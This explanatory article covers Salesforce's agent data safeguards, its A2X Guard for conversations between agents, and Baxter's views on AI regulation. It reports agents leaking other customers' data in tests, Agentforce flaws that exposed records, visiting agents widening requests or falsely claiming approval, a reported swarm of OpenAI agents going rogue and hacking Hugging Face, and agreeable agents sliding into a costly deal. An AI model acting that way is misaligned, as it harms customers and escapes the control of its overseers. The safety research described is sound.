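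Salesforce calls its zero-retention agreements the "first line of defense" for agents, so it now relies on contracts for some of the protection that software used to provide. In 2025 the company also announced plans to run Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock inside its own protected network, so that prompts would not have to leave that network. This protects data better than a promise to delete it, but only for customers who choose those models.

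The other main safeguard is to limit what an agent can read. According to Atlan, a service agent talking to someone who hasn't logged in runs under a dedicated account with its own permissions. If Jim logs in to a customer site, the agent can run under his permissions instead. Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, can also hide sensitive fields when an agent requests them, but this works only for details the agent doesn't need, such as Jim's bank account number.

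On 3 December 2026 Salesforce announced Agent Identity, which gives users finer control over what agents can do. Dotson (2026) reported in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* that a user can let an agent read account details and draft an email but not send it until a person has reviewed it. Desiree Motamedi, the company's chief marketing officer, told Dotson that she gives some agents the same permissions she has. An agent with a senior manager's access could read far more than it needs for a task such as fixing a router.

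### What tests of agents have found

Masking protects Jim's details from the company that runs the LLM. It does little to stop an agent from giving them to the wrong customer, since the software restores the details before anyone reads the reply. Salesforce researchers tested that second risk in 2025.

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce test accounts with records for invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. They created 3,800 work requests covering 19 kinds of task, such as routing a support case or checking a quote against company rules, and another 480 requests for information that an agent should refuse to give. They tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025.

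The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 58% of the consumer company's tasks when a single message contained everything it needed. When a simulated user supplied the information bit by bit, its success rate fell to about 30%. At the company selling to businesses, the rate fell from 54% to 35%. In nine of the 20 failures the researchers examined, the model had not obtained all the information it needed. It was much better at following set workflows, with success rates of 83% and 90% on single messages.

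The confidentiality results were worse. The researchers tested requests for another customer's phone number or order details, and for internal sales analysis or unpublished pricing strategies. In the customer-facing tests, every model refused less than 3% of the time when given ordinary instructions. When the researchers told the models to decline such requests, refusal rates on single messages rose to between 2% and 63%, depending on the model. For most models, the instruction worked less well in longer conversations.

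Huang and colleagues warn that the added instruction made agents worse at their ordinary work. On single messages, the decline was clearest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose success rate on two customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. But the drop was often small: of the other eight models, four lost less than one percentage point and three lost nothing. The low refusal rates are more concerning because prompt defense also works by adding instructions, which alone would have been weak protection with these models.

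The tests used older models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The researchers also connected the models directly to the test accounts instead of running them in Agentforce, where an agent can't reveal a phone number it has no permission to read, even if its judgement is poor.

In 2025 researchers found a serious flaw in Agentforce that could leak customer data, and Salesforce fixed it. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported further weaknesses that exposed customer records to attackers. A zero-retention agreement with an LLM provider does not stop someone from extracting data from the agent itself.

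### Guarding conversations between agents

Businesses' agents now also have to deal with agents from outside. Salesforce's October release lets Agentforce work with agents built on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's platforms, and consumers can send personal agents to contact a company for them. A customer's agent might pass an initial identity check by proving that it acts for the customer, then ask for a flatmate's phone number, which that check would not catch.

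Salesforce AI Research built A2X Guard for such cases with the company's product security team and Office of Ethical and Humane Use. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit et al., 2026) describes a model that examines each incoming message along with the conversation so far and the company's written policies. It scores the message for 17 risks, including leaks of sensitive data and breaches of company rules. Depending on thresholds the company sets, the system lets the message through, holds it for human review or blocks it.

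The history matters because a visiting agent may gradually widen a request or claim that a manager has approved it, and each message can look harmless by itself. The written policies matter because one retailer may allow refunds of up to $500 without approval and another only $50. Staff can change such a rule in plain English without retraining the model.

Salesforce tested the guard on 391 conversations containing 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations. It caught 75% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the harmless messages. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model given the same rules, caught 79% but flagged about a third of the harmless messages. The guard was also at least ten times faster, taking less than a tenth of a second per message.

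The lower false alarm rate is an advantage because people tend to switch off a warning system that is usually wrong. But the guard detected only 75% of the violations in the test and missed about 400, about 60 more than GPT-6 Luna. The figures are Salesforce's own and come from a benchmark in which nobody was adapting their messages to get past this particular guard. A company that used the guard would still need to restrict what its agents can read.

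## Baxter's views on AI regulation

Salesforce adopted its principles, reviews and safeguards voluntarily and can change most of them at any time. Baxter has said since at least 2020 that governments need to regulate AI as well. She has advised public bodies, most closely NIST, the US standards institute.

### Work for NIST and Singapore

Baxter read a draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework during the public comment period. She told Tech Brew in a July 2024 interview that her reaction was, "Oh, my God, this thing isn't usable." She told NIST that if a highly motivated expert couldn't use the draft, people with less motivation and expertise had no chance. She then joined the project as an unpaid visiting fellow. She was its first fellow from outside academia, and NIST had to create a new job code for her.

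NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. A bank that followed it for a loan model would make named people responsible for the model's risks (*govern*) and write down what the model is for and whom it could harm (*map*). It would test for those harms, such as higher error rates for some applicants (*measure*), then decide which to fix first and whether to use the model at all (*manage*). The framework sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two banks could follow it and accept very different error rates.

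Baxter found the published version much more usable than the draft. She says she contributed the view of a practitioner who would have to apply it, but she doesn't specify which changes were hers. She later gave NIST extensive comments on its supplement for generative AI. In July 2024 she was about to start the third year of her fellowship, working on ARIA, a NIST programme for testing AI systems and their effects. Her World Economic Forum biography now describes the fellowship in the past tense.

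In Singapore, Baxter has served on the government's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. She also advises the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI. She says Singapore has refrained from regulating and instead gives companies plenty of resources for building AI responsibly. Her work for both countries has therefore mostly concerned voluntary guidance, although she has also called for binding laws.

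### Privacy law and the shared 80%

Baxter wants the United States to start with a federal privacy law. "If you don't have data ethics, you can't have AI ethics," she told Tech Brew. A company that trains a model on records people never agreed to share has done something wrong before anyone examines the model. She hoped Congress would pass a privacy law in 2024, but it did not.

A privacy law would solve only part of the problem. A company could collect every sales record lawfully and still train a biased lead-scoring model. Strict privacy rules can even hinder checks like the sensitive fields feature, which need data on race to find proxies for it. Baxter has recommended collecting such data to look for correlations but not to make decisions, in a passage that Maguire (2020) put to her in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a narrow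 exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias.

Her second request is that countries coordinate their rules. She estimated that about 80% of the requirements in different regions are "pretty much the same", and she wants governments to agree on those and list what each place adds. A company could then build its product around the shared requirements and check a short list of local ones before selling in a new country. She gave no source for the 80% figure, so it is best read as a guess.

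The plan would save companies a lot of duplicated work, but the remaining 20% probably contains the hardest disagreements. Baxter gave the example of Malaysia, where she said models are not allowed to say anything against the monarchy or Islam. Salesforce has promised to safeguard human rights, which include free expression. The company could look up Malaysia's requirements in a list of local rules, but it would still have to decide whether to build a chatbot that refuses to criticise the monarchy.

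### Regulating uses or regulating models

Baxter favours risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. "We need regulation. We really do," she told Maguire in 2020. She wanted lawmakers to start with uses that affect human rights, including bail and parole, predictive policing, food and housing assistance, and medicine. She pointed out that the law already forbids discrimination in lending, whether a person or a model makes the decision. In other fields, people may not know that AI was involved. For example, a job candidate can't challenge a model's low rating of her résumé if nobody tells her that a model rated it.

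The EU AI Act applies this approach to hiring. It treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, however simple the model is. The company that provides the software must manage its risks, check the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The employer must assign competent people to oversee it. The Act places almost no requirements on a spam filter.

California's SB 1047, a bill the state legislature considered in 2024, based its rules on the scale of a model's training instead. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with mass casualties. A typical résumé-screening model would have fallen far below the threshold, even if it discriminated severely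 against some applicants.

When Tech Brew asked Baxter about the bill that July, she supported its aim but stopped short of endorsing it. She praised its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, for his boldness and said she loved that California was always at the forefront of AI safety. She also wanted more specific wording and some "fine-tuning" of the requirements, but didn't say which ones.

There is a good case for regulating models directly. The same LLM may suggest recipes, help a doctor with a diagnosis and write malicious code, and someone planning a cyberattack won't declare it as a high-risk use. The developer is also in the best position to test a model before release and protect it from theft. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) reports that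 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hack a terrifying wake-up call. Rules for using AI in hiring, credit and medicine would do little to prevent such an incident.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Regulators can estimate it before training begins, and a high threshold spares small companies, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A government can also use both approaches, as the EU has. Its law places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

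In a January 2024 essay for Salesforce (2024), Baxter recalled that many people disliked seat belts until laws requiring them changed what buyers expected. This comparison, her favourite, fits the second approach, perhaps better than she intended. Carmakers have to install seat belts in every car, so the rule applies to the product and not to a particular use.

In the same essay she argued that one accountable person should attest that an AI system has been thoroughly tested and is safe. Otherwise the developer, the business and the user can each blame someone else. But she conceded that the field has no agreed standard for "safe enough". Until it does, the person signing would have to choose the standard as well as judge whether the system meets it.

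### What Salesforce and Benioff want

Salesforce's official position is close to Baxter's. In 2023 the company called for risk-based rules, privacy laws and requirements that work across borders. It argued that a chatbot teaching students to cook needs less oversight than AI that helps diagnose patients. Baxter works with Salesforce's government affairs team, so the agreement is unsurprising, and it is hard to know where she would differ from the company's position if she worked elsewhere.

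Baxter's views were especially hard to separate from Salesforce's in Australia. She visited in October 2024, days after the government finished consulting on ten mandatory guardrails for AI. According to Capital Brief's *Salesforce wants the Australian government to appoint an AI safety officer*, the company preferred adapting existing regulatory frameworks to passing an AI Act. Baxter argued for applying laws "already on the books" wherever possible. The officer Salesforce proposed would oversee how the government's responses fit together across areas such as privacy and copyright law.

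This advice is more cautious than her call for regulation in 2020, though the two are compatible. Existing law can punish a biased loan decision, but a new rule may be needed to make employers disclose that they use AI to screen candidates. Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied mainly on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails. Many business groups had asked for a similar approach, so the outcome is little evidence of Baxter's influence.

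The company also has a financial interest in how lawmakers divide responsibility. Salesforce trains some models of its own but mostly builds its generative products on other firms' models. It wants developers to be responsible for how they train their models, and the businesses that deploy those models to set rules for their use. If an employer's Salesforce agent rejected older applicants, a regulator might blame the LLM's developer for biased training or the employer for bad instructions. Salesforce might pay little unless the law also gave duties to the company that built the software connecting the model to the employer.

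Baxter had made a similar division in 2020, asking for separate rules for the creators, implementers and users of AI. Aliki Foinikopoulou, a public policy director at Salesforce, was clearer about intermediaries, saying in the company's *Navigating Agentic AI’s Future* (2025) that every party from the model's developer to the agent's user should have "appropriate obligations".

A computing threshold would place most of the direct costs on Salesforce's suppliers, but Salesforce (2024) applauded the EU AI Act, which gives it duties as a provider of AI systems. It has also asked for special treatment, urging policymakers in a white paper to distinguish enterprise AI from consumer AI, partly because business customers can negotiate protections in their contracts. A person applying to a bank for a loan can't negotiate such protections. Hiring and lending, where Baxter most wants protection for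 the people affected, are largely enterprise uses.

Benioff has been less willing to ask for regulation. At the company's annual conference in September 2026, he told Herrera that companies must be responsible for their technology "before people are hurt", but declined to say whether governments should regulate them. He dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity. He suggested using product liability law, under which a carmaker can be liable for a faulty vehicle, and ranking companies by their ethical standards.

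Fear of lawsuits can make a company more careful, but the victim has to discover and prove what caused the harm, and Baxter's job candidate doesn't know that a model read her résumé. Benioff also said that only tech companies know what is happening in their labs, so they must hold themselves responsible. That could just as well be a reason for the law to require disclosure.

### How her forecast has held up

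In 2024 Baxter told Tech Brew that regulation would increasingly focus on high-risk uses. Events in California seemed to support her two months later, in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

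A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It is milder than SB 1047 and has no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish their safety protocols, developers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. In an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025), Baxter called SB 53 and the EU AI Act a promising start. She prefers rules based on use, but she evidently doesn't oppose rules for the largest models.

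In Europe, bans on a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, which are closest to Baxter's forecast, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses in May 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026.

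The US government, meanwhile, focused on the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

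Baxter was right that lawmakers would write rules for high-risk uses, but she underestimated how much governments would focus on the models themselves. In the United States, the strongest intervention of 2026 applied to two models regardless of what customers did with them. Such measures can also affect companies that don't develop frontier models, since any business that relied on the withdrawn models would have had to do without them for nearly three weeks.

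### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

Baxter's 2025 essay also considers agents that work across companies. Shared protocols let agents from different developers exchange messages or make payments, but she argues that this does not make the agents safe. Each protocol handles a different part of the exchange, such as permissions or access to tools, so it can be hard to tell where something went wrong. She wants companies to monitor agents continuously and keep records that trace an action from one company's agent to another's.

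Baxter again argues that the rules for AI agents should depend on the stakes. An agent that restocks a warehouse can have more freedom than one that issues small loans in a marginalised community. She also says the people who would suffer from an agent's mistakes should help shape its governance. She extends her argument for harmonisation to agents, warning that a patchwork of regional regulations could hinder innovation.

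Salesforce has published other articles on the subject that could easily be mistaken for Baxter's but are by her colleagues. Andrew Comstock, who runs the company's integration business, wrote *Multi-Agent AI Is Coming Fast. Here’s How to Prepare* (2026). Its chief scientist and chief legal officer wrote *The New AI Trust Architecture*, which proposes that agents carry a verifiable identity and a reputation that follows them from one deal to the next. Salesforce researchers wrote *The A2A Semantic Layer* and thanked Baxter, among others, for her insights.

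The researchers describe a problem that risk-based rules could easily miss. A customer's agent tries to return shoes that don't fit, and the shop's agent asks for a 15% restocking fee. Both agents run on models that learned to be agreeable, so they keep agreeing with each other until the customer keeps the shoes and still pays a 25% fee. If the shoes cost $100, the customer has spent $125 on a pair that doesn't fit. Shoe returns would not count as a high-risk use, but small losses like this could add up across millions of purchases.

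Agents also make differences between countries' laws harder to avoid. Foinikopoulou asked whose law applies when an American agent deals with a Japanese one. A company can usually decide whether to open an office in Japan, but it may not notice when a customer's agent contacts it from there. Governments have begun to study such cases. In August 2026 Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues. It sets out an analytical framework for organisations whose agents deal with agents outside their control.
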